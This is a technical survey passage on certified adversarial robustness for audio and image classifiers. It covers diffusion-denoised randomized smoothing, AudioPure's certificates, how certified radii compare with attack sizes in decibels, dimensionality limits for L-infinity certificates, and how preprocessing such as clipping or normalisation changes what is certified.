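Earlier defences used denoisers to remove the attacker's change, and stronger attacks broke them. Here the denoiser only has to remove the Gaussian noise that the tester added. Salman and colleagues trained it in two ways. The simpler one minimises the squared difference between D(x + ε) and x, which requires clean examples but no labels. The other trains D so that f gives the denoised copy the same label as the clean original. This requires gradients through f, so for a black-box classifier they used other networks as stand-ins. Compared with full access to f,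 using stand-ins reduced the share of images certified at a radius of 0.5 from 33% to 31% on ImageNet and from 41% to 20% on CIFAR-10. They also put denoisers in front of four commercial image-recognition services.

These denoisers each handled one noise level. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, replaced them with a diffusion model, a network that generates images or sounds by learning to undo the gradual addition of noise. Its training examples at step t have the form

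x_t = √α_t · x + √(1 − α_t) · z,

where z is standard Gaussian noise and α_t shrinks as t grows. Smoothing produces x + σz instead. Multiplying that by √α_t gives the form the model expects, provided that

σ² = (1 − α_t)/α_t.

The tester solves for the diffusion timestep t, rescales each noisy copy, and uses the diffusion model to estimate the clean input. The same diffusion model works for every σ, and neither it nor the classifier needs further training.

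| Remedy | Access to the classifier | What needs training | ImageNet, certified at radius 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | labels | nothing | 4% |
| Noise training | weights | classifier | 49% |
| Adversarial training of the smoothed classifier | weights | classifier | 56% |
| Denoiser trained with stand-ins | labels | denoiser | 31% |
| Denoiser trained through the classifier | gradients | denoiser | 33% |
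| Ready-made diffusion model | labels | nothing | 71% |

The comparison somewhat favors the diffusion model in the last row. The other rows use a ResNet-50, a mid-sized network, while Carlini and colleagues used a classifier with 305 million parameters, a denoiser with 552 million, and extra training data. On CIFAR-10, a smaller classifier trained without extra data reached 55.7% at radius 0.5, compared with 63.0% for the larger one. Fine-tuning the smaller one on denoised images raised it to 63.8%, but this again requires access to the classifier's weights. The diffusion model's advantage also disappears at large radii. At radius 3 on ImageNet, the diffusion method certified 13.1%, compared with 23.4% for the best specially trained model.

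Diffusion models normally remove noise in many small steps, adding a little fresh noise after each. Carlini and colleagues got better results from a single step. Repeated denoising produced sharper pictures, but some of the detail was invented and belonged to a different class. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) likewise describes how errors build up over repeated denoising until the result differs substantially from the clean image. The fresh noise seems to be the main cause, because a multi-step method that adds none beat the single step. With the smaller classifier at σ = 1.0, that method raised accuracy from 35.8% to 53.8%, but it needed 35 runs of the diffusion model per copy.

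### AudioPure's certificates for spoken digits

In *Defending Against Adversarial Audio via Diffusion Model*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2023) applied the method to audio as AudioPure and tested it on recordings of the ten spoken digits. The denoiser was DiffWave, a ready-made diffusion model for waveforms, and the classifier was an ordinary network that works on a mel spectrogram. For certification, they made 100,000 noisy copies of each clip's waveform and denoised each copy in one step. They compared this with smoothing the same classifier without denoising and with smoothing a classifier trained on noise of the same level.

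| Certified accuracy (%) at L2 radius | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 | 1.25 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched classifier, σ = 0.5 | 30 | 21 | 12 | 6 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Noise-trained classifier, σ = 0.5 | 49 | 39 | 33 | 23 | 14 | 6 | 3 |
| AudioPure, σ = 0.5 | 45 | 40 | 35 | 27 | 21 | 17 | 13 |
| Untouched classifier, σ = 1.0 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 7 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Noise-trained classifier, σ = 1.0 | 18 | 15 | 11 | 10 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
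| AudioPure, σ = 1.0 | 27 | 22 | 16 | 15 | 12 | 11 | 8 |

At σ = 0.5, the denoiser greatly improves the untouched classifier's results. Compared with noise training, it does worse at radius 0, barely better at other small radii, and substantially better from a radius of 1.0 upwards. Certifying a radius of 0.25 requires a lower bound of 69% on the winning share of votes, whereas 1.5 requires 99.87%, so AudioPure evidently brings the votes on its easiest clips much closer to unanimous. Based on the table, someone who can retrain the model and cares about radii near 0.25 has little reason to prefer either method. If they cannot retrain it, the relevant comparison is 40% against 21%.

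Raising σ to 1.0 made AudioPure worse at every radius listed. The comparison with noise training is also less informative at that level, since Wu and colleagues suspect that the training may have failed to converge on such noisy data. The untouched classifier's score fell oddly little, from 8% at radius 0 to 7% at 0.75. A network that labels almost any loud noise as the same digit would produce similar figures, because it would be right on about a tenth of the clips and its answer would rarely change.

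These accuracies are low for a ten-word task because the noise is so strong. At σ = 0.5, it is five times the level of the one-second example clip used earlier, and 25 times the strongest noise in Park and colleagues' experiments. The exact level is slightly uncertain because Wu and colleagues' appendix writes the noise as √σ·z instead of σ·z, which would mean a standard deviation of 0.71 in the rows marked 0.5. This may be a notation error. If it is not, radii computed with 0.5 are too small, so the guarantees still hold.

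### The attack result and the certified result

Wu and colleagues also attacked AudioPure using gradients computed through both the diffusion model and the classifier. After 100 attack steps, with changes limited to an L2 norm of 0.253, 84% of the answers were still correct, compared with 65% for an adversarially trained classifier and 0% for an undefended one. Accuracy with AudioPure was also 84% under their L-infinity attacks, which could change each sample by up to 0.002. Changing all 16,000 samples by that amount gives an L2 norm of 0.253.

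The 84% and the certified 40% at radius 0.25 come from different systems. The attacked system adds noise for three diffusion steps, removes it in three reverse steps and gives one answer. It was 97% accurate on clean clips. The certified system adds far more noise, removes it in one step and takes a vote. If DiffWave follows the noise schedule that Wu and colleagues list for their spectrogram model, three steps add noise with a standard deviation of about 0.024. Even 100,000 unanimous votes at that noise level would certify a radius of only 0.093, so the attacked system could not have been certified at 0.25. Adding enough noise to make that radius possible reduces accuracy by about half.

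The two percentages also bound robustness from opposite sides. The 84% is an upper bound that a better attack could lower, though the experiment doesn't show by how much. Apart from sampling error, the 40% is a lower bound on the smoothed classifier's accuracy under any change smaller than 0.25. The true accuracy is probably not much higher, because the same classifier had a certified accuracy of 45% at radius 0, and its accuracy under attack could exceed that only through clips on which the right digit won with less than half of the votes. The gap between 84% and 40% is therefore mostly due to the extra noise rather than to looseness in the proof.

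The attack was strong, since accuracy levelled off after about 70 steps and averaging the gradient over more draws of AudioPure's randomness made hardly any difference. But the best number of diffusion steps depended on the size of the attack, so a defender who does not know the attacker's limit has to guess how many to use. Against ten-step attacks that moved samples by up to 0.002, accuracy was 94% with one diffusion step and 67% with ten. At a limit of 0.016, it was 0% with one step and 69% with five. Cleaning the spectrogram with an image-style diffusion model gave 99% accuracy on clean clips but only 49% under the L2 attack. Against FAKEBOB, an attack that only queries the system, adversarial training did better than AudioPure, with 92% accuracy against 86%.

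### Running cost

On a consumer graphics card, Wu and colleagues processed a clip of about one second in 0.097 seconds without the defence, 0.552 seconds with one diffusion step and 2.68 seconds with ten. At 0.552 seconds each, processing 100,000 copies of a single clip one after another would take more than 15 hours. Processing copies in large batches is much faster. Carlini and colleagues ran 825 small images a second through the denoiser and classifier on a data-centre card, a rate that would take about two minutes for 100,000 copies. *Consistency Purification* (2024) uses a model designed to denoise images in a single step, as an alternative to more accurate but much slower methods. If the classifier is a remote service, the denoiser can run locally, but the service still has to label every copy.

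### Audio purification since AudioPure

Later audio work has mostly kept the cleaning and left out the vote. In *Positive-Incentive Noise Predictor for Adversarial Purification in Speaker Verification*, Bai, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested how much each stage of AudioPure contributes. They measured the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where a system rejects genuine speakers as often as it accepts impostors. Attacks raised it from 1.25% to 69.35%. AudioPure with one diffusion step lowered it to 3.85%, and adding the noise without removing it lowered it to 4.05%. At such low noise, the denoiser contributed almost nothing to robustness and slightly raised the error on unattacked recordings, from 2.80% to 2.90%. The denoiser matters more for certification at σ = 0.5, where the unchanged classifier performs poorly on noisy recordings and denoising corrects many of its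 votes.

Bai and colleagues therefore dropped the denoiser and trained a network to predict helpful noise for each recording. With two steps of this noise, the FAKEBOB attack's success rate fell from 76.60% to 2.40%. They measured errors under attack, sound quality and speed, but not a certified radius. Voting over copies with this learned noise would not give the standard certificate, because the noise changes with the recording and the proof requires the same noise distribution around the original and perturbed recordings. Adding Gaussian noise first and treating the learned noise as part of the classifier would restore the proof, but the certified radius might be small.

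*De-AntiFake* (2025) uses purification as an attack, to remove the faint perturbations that some people add to recordings of their voice to prevent cloning. It does not aim to certify a classifier.

Kayhan and Yan (2026), in *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection*, protect detectors of synthetic speech with a system that lightly cleans each recording and checks how far the detector's score moves. Recordings with a small shift go through unchanged, and the rest get a stronger cleaning. They report that the system performed best among ten defences on three detectors and remained effective against an attack that takes the defence into account, but they claim no certificate. In principle, a tester could smooth the whole chain, since it is one function of its input. But the smoothing noise might shift the score of every copy enough to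 trigger the stronger cleaning.

Kayhan and Yan also point out that a purifier may remove the faint traces of speech synthesis that a detector relies on, along with the noise, so they trained their diffusion model on both real and synthetic speech. A certified version would have the same problem. If its denoiser were trained only on real speech, the noisy copies of a fake recording could all come out sounding genuine, and the vote would then certify the wrong answer with a large radius.

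## How the certified change compares in size with the noise and with attacks

A smoothed classifier has to label recordings with added noise much larger than the change it certifies. Even when all 10,000 votes agree, the noise is about 40 times as large as the certified change for a one-second clip, and 88 times as large for a five-second clip. For this reason, the certified change on audio is often smaller than the changes attackers make.

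### From the noise level to the certified SNR

Let d be the number of samples in the recording. The square of each noise sample averages σ², so the norm of the noise vector is about σ√d. For the one-second clip, √d is about 126.5, and the standard deviation of the norm is only about 0.7σ. With σ = 0.01, nearly all noisy copies are at a distance of 1.24 to 1.29 from the original, but 10,000 copies can certify a radius of at most 0.032.

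The radius is so much smaller than the total noise because the proof depends only on the noise in the direction of the attacker's change, which has a standard deviation of σ however long the recording is. The tester doesn't know which direction an attacker will choose, so the noise has to cover all 16,000 dimensions, and the classifier has to handle all of it.

SNR puts both sizes on one scale. The noise SNR is 20 · log₁₀(‖x‖₂ / (σ√d)). The certified SNR is 20 · log₁₀(‖x‖₂ / R), the SNR of a change exactly as large as the certified radius. Substituting R = σ · Φ⁻¹(pA) gives

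certified SNR = noise SNR + 10 · log₁₀(d) − 20 · log₁₀(Φ⁻¹(pA)),

where pA stands for the lower bound on the winning label's vote share. A lower certified SNR is better, because it means that the certificate covers a larger change. The term with d is the cost of length, and the last term is what a clear vote wins back. At the sampling ceiling for 10,000 copies, that last term is 10.1 dB, which leaves these gaps:

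| Recording at 16 kHz | Samples | 10 · log₁₀(d) | Certified change lies below the noise by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 16,000 | 42.0 dB | 31.9 dB |
| 3 seconds | 48,000 | 46.8 dB | 36.7 dB |
| 5 seconds | 80,000 | 49.0 dB | 38.9 dB |
| 1 minute | 960,000 | 59.8 dB | 49.7 dB |

Querying the classifier on 100,000 copies instead of 10,000 narrows the gap by at most 1.5 dB, while each doubling of the recording's length widens it by 3 dB.

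An ImageNet photograph with 150,528 inputs has a gap of 41.7 dB, which is larger than the gap for the five-second clip. Smoothing still works better on photographs because image classifiers can learn to recognise objects even when the noise has a standard deviation of half the range from black to white. The usefulness of a certificate on audio also depends on how much noise the classifier can tolerate.

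### The certificates for keywords and environmental sounds

The formula can be checked against the waveform results of Park and colleagues. The accuracy columns show the share of clips with a correct answer and a radius above zero. The noise SNR is not in their paper and was calculated from their figures.

| σ | Noise SNR | Median radius | Keywords: accuracy | Keywords: median certified SNR | Environmental sounds: accuracy | Environmental sounds: median certified SNR |
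|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0025 | 52.0 dB | 0.007996 | 92.25% | 83.98 dB | 68.70% | 90.97 dB |
| 0.005 | 46.0 dB | 0.015993 | 92.55% | 77.96 dB | 68.53% | 84.95 dB |
| 0.01 | 40.0 dB | 0.031986 | 92.65% | 71.94 dB | 68.17% | 78.93 dB |
| 0.02 | 34.0 dB | 0.063972 | 92.10% | 65.92 dB | 65.53% | 72.91 dB |

Park and colleagues scaled every clip to the same root-mean-square level but do not state that level. A level of 1 reproduces all eight certified SNRs to two decimal places, so the noise SNRs in the table are calculated using that level.

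At every noise level, the environmental sounds have a certified SNR 6.99 dB higher than the keywords, which is a weaker guarantee. Park and colleagues correctly attribute this to "different waveform energies", but the energies differ only because the environmental clips are five times as long (10 · log₁₀(5) = 6.99). All the median radii are at the sampling ceiling of 3.2σ, so any two classifiers that vote nearly unanimously on clips of these lengths would produce the same gap. The difference between the two tasks appears in the accuracy columns.

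The noise could also have been much stronger. Even the strongest noise is 34 dB quieter than the recording. From the weakest level to the strongest, the certified SNR improves by 18 dB, while accuracy changes only slightly more than the spread Park and colleagues report between runs. If the keyword network could learn to work at a noise SNR of 10 dB and its votes stayed unanimous, the certified SNR would be about 42 dB.

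### How large attacks are

Early attacks on speech systems give an idea of the sizes of change that a certificate would have to cover. Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Audio Adversarial Examples*, attacked DeepSpeech, a network that transcribes speech. They chose ten wrong sentences for each of 100 recordings and used gradients to search for a quiet change that made the network produce exactly the chosen sentence. They succeeded every time, with about an hour of computing per example. The average distortion was −31 dB, and 95% of the changes lay between −15 and −45 dB. An improved search lowered the average to −38 dB, but those changes worked reliably only with a simpler method of turning the network's output into text.

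Like the figures of Ryou and colleagues, these compare the loudest sample of the change with that of the recording, so reversing their sign does not always give the SNR. The conversion depends on the ratio of the loudest sample to the root-mean-square level in each signal. In the example clip used earlier, that ratio is five. If the attacker's change has the same ratio, −31 dB corresponds to an SNR of 31 dB. If the change moves every sample by its maximum, the SNR is only 17 dB.

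Li, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Fool the Speaker Recognition*, trained a small network to add a disturbance to any recording without a new search for each one. They attacked SincNet, which identifies speakers from the waveform, and tested on recordings from 462 people. The attack raised the share of misidentified sentences from 1.5% to 99.2% at a reported average SNR of 57.2 dB. A quieter version, at 59.0 dB, still caused an error rate of 90.5%. The disturbed speech scored 4.2 out of a maximum of 4.5 on PESQ, an automatic estimate of how listeners would rate the sound quality.

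The 57.2 dB figure is doubtful because the SNR formula that Li and colleagues print squares the energy ratio before taking the logarithm, which doubles the result. By the usual definition, the figure would be 28.6 dB. The square may be a misprint, but their training method makes the lower figure more plausible. The method penalised the size of a change only where a sample moved by more than 0.01. On a clip with a root-mean-square level of 0.1, the typical change per sample would be 0.00014 at 57.2 dB, about 70 times smaller than that threshold, and 0.0037 at 28.6 dB.

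A newer attack, from the 2023 AudioPure experiments, is closer to the keyword task because it targets a spoken-digit classifier. It limits the L2 norm of the change to 0.253, which corresponds to an SNR of 34 dB on a one-second clip with a level of 0.1.

The SNR formula can also be used to calculate how much noise a tester would have to add for a certificate to cover each of these changes. The values in the right-hand column are calculated for a one-second clip and 10,000 unanimous votes.

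| Attack | SNR of the change | Noise SNR needed |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker attack of Li and colleagues, as reported | 57.2 dB | 25.3 dB |
| Spoken-digit attack from 2023, clip level of 0.1 | 34.0 dB | 2.0 dB |
| Transcription attack of Carlini and Wagner, change as spiky as the clip | 31 dB | −0.9 dB |
| Speaker attack of Li and colleagues, usual definition of SNR | 28.6 dB | −3.3 dB |
| Transcription attack of Carlini and Wagner, every sample moved equally | 17 dB | −14.9 dB |

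Noise at an SNR of 25 dB is feasible, since it is only about 9 dB louder than the strongest noise in Park and colleagues' experiments. All the other rows require noise about as loud as the speech or louder. The change in the 2023 attack is about 40 times the best median radius for keywords when both are measured relative to the recording.

Smoothing can certify changes of this size, but accuracy drops considerably. AudioPure's certificates at radii of 0.25 and 1.5 covered 40% and 13% of the spoken digits. For a clip with a level of 0.1, these radii correspond to changes 34 dB and 18.5 dB quieter than the clip, but the smoothing noise was 14 dB louder than the clip.

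These comparisons show only rough orders of magnitude, because the models and tasks differ. Making a transcriber output a chosen sentence is harder than changing one label among twelve, so a keyword classifier might fail at a much smaller change than DeepSpeech did. All three attacks also relied on gradients from the target network, or from the network and its defence together. A smoothed classifier's certificate does not cover changes at these SNRs, but the attacks do not show that the classifier would fail there, because they targeted networks without a voting step.

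### From an L2 radius to a limit on each sample

Many attacks limit the largest change to any one sample instead of the L2 norm. Against these, a certificate with radius R guarantees robustness only to changes of up to R/√d per sample. The ratio of the recording's root-mean-square level to this limit, in decibels, equals the certified SNR. For the keyword clips at σ = 0.02, the certified SNR is 65.9 dB, so each sample may change by about one two-thousandth of the root-mean-square level.

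The certified change to each sample can be smaller than one step of a 16-bit recording, which is 1/32,768. For a recording with a root-mean-square level of 0.1, at the largest median radius in Park and colleagues' table, each sample can change by about 1.7 steps in a keyword clip and 0.7 of a step in an environmental clip.

The certified change per sample is even smaller for longer clips with smaller radii. *Certification of Speaker Recognition Models to Additive Perturbations* (Korzh, Karimov and colleagues, 2024) uses three-second clips, which have 48,000 samples. If such a clip has a certified radius of 0.004, a change spread evenly over all the samples can move each one by at most 0.004/219, or 0.000018, which is about 0.6 of a 16-bit step. An attacker who changes every sample by one step therefore exceeds the radius, which allows one-step changes to at most 17,179 of the 48,000 samples.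 Saving a higher-resolution recording as a 16-bit file adds rounding errors with a norm of about 0.0019, nearly half the radius.

Dividing by √d may understate how much change a particular classifier can withstand. If its answer depended on a single sample, that sample could change by the full radius R without altering the answer. But a tester who sees only votes cannot distinguish such a classifier from one that adds up small effects across the whole recording.

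### Why a different kind of noise does not help

Gaussian noise spreads equally in all directions, which suits the L2 norm. For the L-infinity norm, three papers from 2020 show that no choice of noise avoids the factor √d if the certificate uses only the vote shares. When Cohen and colleagues published their theorem, they had suspected that other noise distributions would give similarly natural guarantees for other norms.

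*Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (Kumar, Levine and colleagues, 2020) gives the simplest argument. It assumes that the noise for each sample is drawn independently from the same symmetric distribution, with standard deviation σ. Consider a base classifier that adds up all d samples and compares the total with thresholds. The noise in the total has a standard deviation of only σ√d, while an attacker who raises every sample by r raises the total by dr. The thresholds must lie within a few multiples of σ√d of the original total, because otherwise the noisy copies would never cross them and the vote would be unanimous. A per-sample change of a few multiples of σ/√d can therefore change the answer. The shape of the noise distribution hardly matters, because a sum of many independent terms is close to Gaussian.

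With vote shares p₁ and p₂ for the two leading labels, and p₁ at least one half, Kumar and colleagues prove that the certified per-sample limit is at most

σ / (2√(2d)) · (1/√(1 − p₁) + 1/√p₂).

If the votes split 99 to 1, this bound is 7.1σ/√d. Gaussian noise already achieves 2.3σ/√d, so no other noise in this class can do more than about three times as well at the same σ. The general bound becomes looser as the vote approaches unanimity, but a second bound, for a family of distributions that includes Gaussian, Laplace and uniform noise, stays tight. At the ceiling for 10,000 votes, the second bound limits any improvement over Gaussian noise to a factor of 3.4, or less than 11 dB.

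Noise drawn uniformly from a cube gives a much smaller certified limit than Gaussian noise, even though the changes that an L-infinity limit allows also form a cube. Its per-sample limit is below 3.5σ/d however clear the vote is. For a one-second clip, that is over 100 times smaller than the Gaussian ceiling.

Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020), in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, drop the assumption of independent samples and allow any noise distribution, provided that it stays the same for every input. They require it to protect every possible base classifier. Whenever the winning label leads by more than a share m of the votes, the answer must survive all changes of up to r per sample. The noise around the original and the noise around the altered input must then be hard to tell apart, and so the noise must be widely spread along the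 direction of the change. The cube of allowed changes contains at least d/2 directions at right angles to one another in which a change can have a length of r√d. The noise has to be wide in all of them at once. Its average square per sample must therefore be at least

r² · d · (1 − m) / (800 · m²).

So the noise power per sample must grow in proportion to the recording's length, while the recording's own level stays the same. Blum and colleagues conclude that certifying an L2 radius with Gaussian noise and dividing it by √d is almost optimal.

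"Almost" refers to the rate of growth. With a lead of 50 percentage points, the theorem requires a noise standard deviation of at least 0.05 · r√d, while Gaussian smoothing needs about 1.5 · r√d, 30 times as much. For a clip of fixed length, the theorem alone therefore doesn't rule out a much better kind of noise with dependent samples, but it shows that any such advantage can't keep growing as recordings get longer.

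*Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (Yang, Duan and colleagues, 2020) proves the broadest of the three results, which holds even if the noise changes arbitrarily from one input to the next. The proof considers two labels and requires both robustness and a minimal form of accuracy. Robustness means that if a label's vote share is somewhat above one half at one input, it stays at or above one half at every input within the certified distance. Accuracy means that for any two inputs at least one unit apart, some base classifier would receive noticeably different vote shares. For the L-infinity norm, both requirements can be met only if the certified distance shrinks at least as fast as 1/√d. The proof leaves the constants unspecified, so it does not give a numerical limit for a particular clip. Yang and colleagues point out that the result also applies to current methods for many labels,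 which bound the top two labels separately.

The accuracy requirement they call very mild may not be necessary for audio. Two recordings that differ by one unit in a single sample are one unit apart, and a keyword classifier does not need to distinguish them. Recordings of different words differ in thousands of samples. Two unrelated one-second clips with a level of 0.1 are about 18 apart in L2 norm. With σ = 5, which makes the noise 34 dB louder than the speech, an ideal detector given both exact clips would match 96% of the noisy copies to the right clip. The certified per-sample limit could then be about 0.07, or 70% of the speech level.

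A real keyword classifier has no access to the clips in advance, and people say the same word in many different ways, so it fails at much lower noise levels. The theorems show that useful L-infinity certificates for speech need very loud noise, whatever its shape. They don't rule out such certificates, but we lack classifiers that still recognise words in that much noise.

### Attempts to get round the limit

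All three results assume that the tester uses only vote shares, so Yang and colleagues suggest collecting more information about the base classifier. They cite a method that enlarges the radius by computing many statistics of the classifier's outputs, but it takes about 100 times as long. They also suggest looking for smoothing schemes that make better use of having many labels, since nobody had shown that the barrier applies to all such schemes.

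Pfrommer, Anderson and Sojoudi (2023), in *Projected Randomized Smoothing for Certified Adversarial Robustness*, reduce the number of dimensions instead. They find the p directions in which the training examples vary most and discard the rest of each input. They add noise only to the p remaining numbers, rebuild a full-sized input and classify it. If U is the matrix whose columns are the kept directions, the certificate covers every change δ with

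‖Uᵀδ‖₂ ≤ R.

This region is a cylinder. Changes along the kept directions must stay within R, but changes along the discarded directions can be any size because the projection removes them before classification. Because this region has no single radius, Pfrommer and colleagues measure its volume inside the range of possible inputs. On CIFAR-10 and SVHN, datasets of small images and house numbers, the volume was many orders of magnitude larger than for earlier methods. They also show that classifiers without the projection can be attacked along the discarded directions, which contribute nothing to accuracy.

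Volume overstates the protection, however, because an attacker needs only one weak direction, and the certificate still ends at R along the kept directions. The gain for the L-infinity norm can also be very small. Suppose the kept directions include a single steady tone. An attacker can add a square wave of the same frequency, which moves every sample up or down by the same amount, and the projection keeps 90% of its norm. The per-sample limit is then at most 11% larger than R/√d, however many other directions the projection discards.

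Projection could do more to narrow the gap between the noise and the certified change, because p replaces d in the SNR formula. For a one-second clip reduced to 400 numbers, the gap at the ceiling would shrink from 31.9 to 15.9 dB. The certified change would grow by 16 dB if the classifier could tolerate the same total noise energy in the 400 directions that carry most of the signal, but it is unlikely to tolerate that much.

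Halving the sampling rate of a 16 kHz recording is a crude projection of this kind. It narrows the gap by 3 dB and discards everything above 4 kHz. This would remove the strongest part of the disturbances that Li and colleagues generated, which was between 7 and 8 kHz. But those disturbances contained energy at all frequencies, and an attacker who knew about the projection could concentrate on frequencies below 4 kHz.

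Raising the vote share also enlarges the radius, but doing so by discarding noisy copies on which the classifier is unsure can produce false certificates. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar, 2026) shows this. If a system discards 90% of the copies and one label gets 90% of the rest, that label's vote share appears to be 90%. But only 9% of all the noisy copies were kept and received that label, and the smoothing proof applies to this smaller share. The fraction kept can also change when an attacker alters the input.

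In the simplest example from Khilji and colleagues, the input is a single number, σ is 1, and a confidence filter keeps only noisy values below −1 or above 1. At an input of −0.1, one label gets 57.6% of the surviving votes, and the usual formula gives a radius of 0.19. But the answer changes at 0, which is only 0.1 away. Khilji and colleagues also found such failures in a published confidence filter. They fix the problem by computing each label's share of all the copies, including the discarded ones, which gives a radius of exactly 0.1 in this example.

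The usual formula remains valid if a filter keeps only the noisy copies that fall in a fixed, convex region, meaning one that contains the line segment between any two of its points. A filter that keeps only the copies whose samples all lie between −1 and 1 meets this condition.

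## Waveform, features or normalised audio: which input is certified

A smoothing certificate covers changes to the list of numbers that received the noise. With photographs, that list is almost always the pixels. An audio program resamples a recording, sets its level, sometimes clips it and then computes a log-mel table. A tester can add noise after any of these steps. Park and colleagues compared three options and found that each gives a valid certificate, but for changes to a different list of numbers.

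The front end ψ turns a waveform x into its log-mel table z = ψ(x), and the network h labels the table, so the base classifier is f(x) = h(ψ(x)). T denotes any processing between the noise and the classifier.

| Where the noise goes | Certified function | Certified set |
|---|---|---|
| On the waveform | majority vote over f(x + ε) | all waveforms within R of x |
| On the log-mel table | majority vote over h(z + η) | all tables within R_z of z |
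| On the waveform, followed by T | majority vote over f(T(x + ε)) | all waveforms within R of x |

In the last case, the theorem applies with T as part of the base classifier, just as it does with a denoiser, and the radius still measures changes to x. When Park and colleagues derive this case, they write, "What changes is the certified function, not the certified set". But in their results section, they contradict this by saying that clipping changes the certified set. If a product clips every recording, its owner will want the certificate for f with clipping, but that certificate guarantees nothing about f without clipping.

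For log-mel tables, the certified set also changes, because a ball of tables does not correspond to a ball of waveforms. For example, flipping the sign of every sample leaves the table unchanged, because the front end squares the magnitude of each frequency. But for a one-second clip with a root-mean-square (RMS) level of 1, the negated waveform is 253 away from the original in L2 norm, about 4,000 times the largest median radius in the waveform experiments.

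### The comparison on keywords and environmental sounds

Park and colleagues trained three networks, each from a different random starting point, on 12 keyword classes from Speech Commands. For environmental sounds they used ESC-50, which is split into five parts of 400 clips. Each part serves once as the test set, with three networks trained each time. The classifier is a small convolutional network with four blocks. It computes the log-mel spectrogram internally, so the tester can add noise before or after that step.

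The figures below are the shares of clips with a correct answer and a radius above zero.

| Data | σ | Noise on the waveform | Alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESC-50 | 0.02 | 65.53% | 68.42% (noise on features) |
| Speech Commands | 0.02 | 92.10% | 91.59% (noise on features) |
| ESC-50 | 0.0025 | 68.70% | 53.70% (clipping after the noise) |
| Speech Commands | 0.0025 | 92.25% | 80.05% (clipping after the noise) |

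On ESC-50, the result for features is 2.89 points higher than the result for the waveform. Park and colleagues warn against reading this as better robustness, since the two percentages concern different sets of changes. The noise levels are not comparable either. Both are 0.02, but on the waveform that means a fiftieth of the recording's level, while in the feature table it means a shift in a logarithm. If the logarithm is natural, which the paper does not specify, a typical shift of 0.02 changes the energy in a cell by 2%, or 0.09 dB. Noise that mild probably leaves the network close to its ordinary accuracy, and the features result of 68.42% is close to the 68.70% at the weakest waveform noise. The gap is also no larger than the 2.95-point spread reported for the waveform result, although a clip-by-clip comparison might have been more precise.

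### A check on the 230- to 351-fold changes

To measure how much the processing after the noise alters the change that reaches the classifier, Park and colleagues calculated the ratio

‖T(x + ε) − x‖₂ / ‖ε‖₂,

which equals 1 if T does nothing. They tried four policies at σ = 0.0025.

| Processing after the noise | Speech Commands | ESC-50 |
|---|---|---|
| None (fixed gain) | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Rescaling to the clean clip's RMS level | 0.999985 | 0.999996 |
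| Clipping to the range −1 to 1 | 271.65 | 230.64 |
| Peak normalisation | 351.03 | 350.61 |

The paper's abstract summarises the last two rows as a change in the effective perturbation of "roughly 230–351×". These figures are less dramatic given the scale of the recordings, and one of them does not fit the formula printed in the paper. The following check of the numbers is not from the paper.

The certified SNRs are consistent with clips that have an RMS level of 1. Such a clip must have samples beyond ±1, unless every sample is exactly 1 or −1. Clipping therefore alters the clean recording even without noise. At σ = 0.0025, the norm of the noise is 1/400 of the clip's. Dividing the reported 271.65 by 400 gives 0.68, so clipping removed a signal with 68% of the norm of a typical keyword clip. For environmental sounds, the figure is 58%.

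The ratio mostly divides the damage done to the clean recording by a very small number. At σ = 0.02 the same clipping would give a ratio of about 34, and as the noise approached zero it would grow without limit. If the same recordings had a level of 0.1 and peaks below 0.9, with the noise reduced in proportion, clipping would have no effect and the ratio would be 1.

The lower accuracy after clipping probably has the same cause. The network was trained on unclipped recordings, then tested on recordings where the distortion from clipping was only 3.4 dB quieter than the speech, compared with 52 dB for the noise itself. Testing the network on clipped recordings without noise would show how much of the 12.2-point loss on keywords comes from clipping alone, but the paper doesn't report this test.

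The peak-normalisation row seems to come from a different rule than the printed formula, though only the code could confirm this. The formula multiplies the noisy clip by the clean clip's largest sample, or peak, and divides it by the noisy clip's peak. Noise at this level moves the peak by only a few thousandths, so for a clip with a peak of 8, the formula would change the gain by about 0.03% and give a ratio of about 1.01. The reported ratio of 351 fits a program that scales every noisy clip to a peak of 1. Such a program changes a clip with peak P by a fraction 1 − 1/P of its norm, and 400 × (1 − 1/P) = 351 gives a peak of 8.2 times the RMS level, which is plausible for speech. The ESC-50 figure gives 8.1.

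The difference between the two rules matters for the proof. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy* (Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues, 2018) requires that when noise is added inside a network, nothing after the noise uses the clean input again. The printed formula breaks this condition because it needs the clean clip's peak. A tester could fix that peak as a constant, but a deployed system would compute it from the altered recording, and the certificate would not cover that system. Scaling to a peak of 1 uses only the noisy clip, so it satisfies the condition.

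None of this affects Park and colleagues' main argument, that processing applied after the noise is added changes the function being certified. But the factors in the hundreds come from this choice of scale and do not measure how clipping affects certificates in general.

### Gain applied before the noise

In the reference experiments, Park and colleagues compute the gain once from the clean clip and keep it fixed, so the certificate covers x + δ at that gain. A device that receives an altered recording computes the gain from that recording, so its normalised waveform differs slightly from x + δ.

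With RMS normalisation the difference is negligible. Suppose a device multiplies a recording by s to bring it to level 1, and the normalised clip with d samples has radius R. The device's answer then stays the same for every change to the original recording smaller than

(R/s) · √(1 − R²/(4d)).

The square-root factor is the only loss from recomputing the gain. For a one-second clip and R = 0.064, it is within one part in ten million of 1. To a first approximation, recomputing the RMS level cancels only the part of the change parallel to the recording, so it never magnifies the rest.

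Peak normalisation is much more fragile. An attacker who slightly raises the loudest sample makes the device turn down all the others. For small changes, this can make the effect ‖x‖₂/‖x‖∞ times as large as it would be with a fixed gain. For a clip whose peak is 8.2 times its RMS level, that factor is about 15 if the clip lasts one second and about 35 if it lasts five. A certified radius computed at a fixed gain would have to shrink by roughly that factor to cover a device that recomputes the peak.

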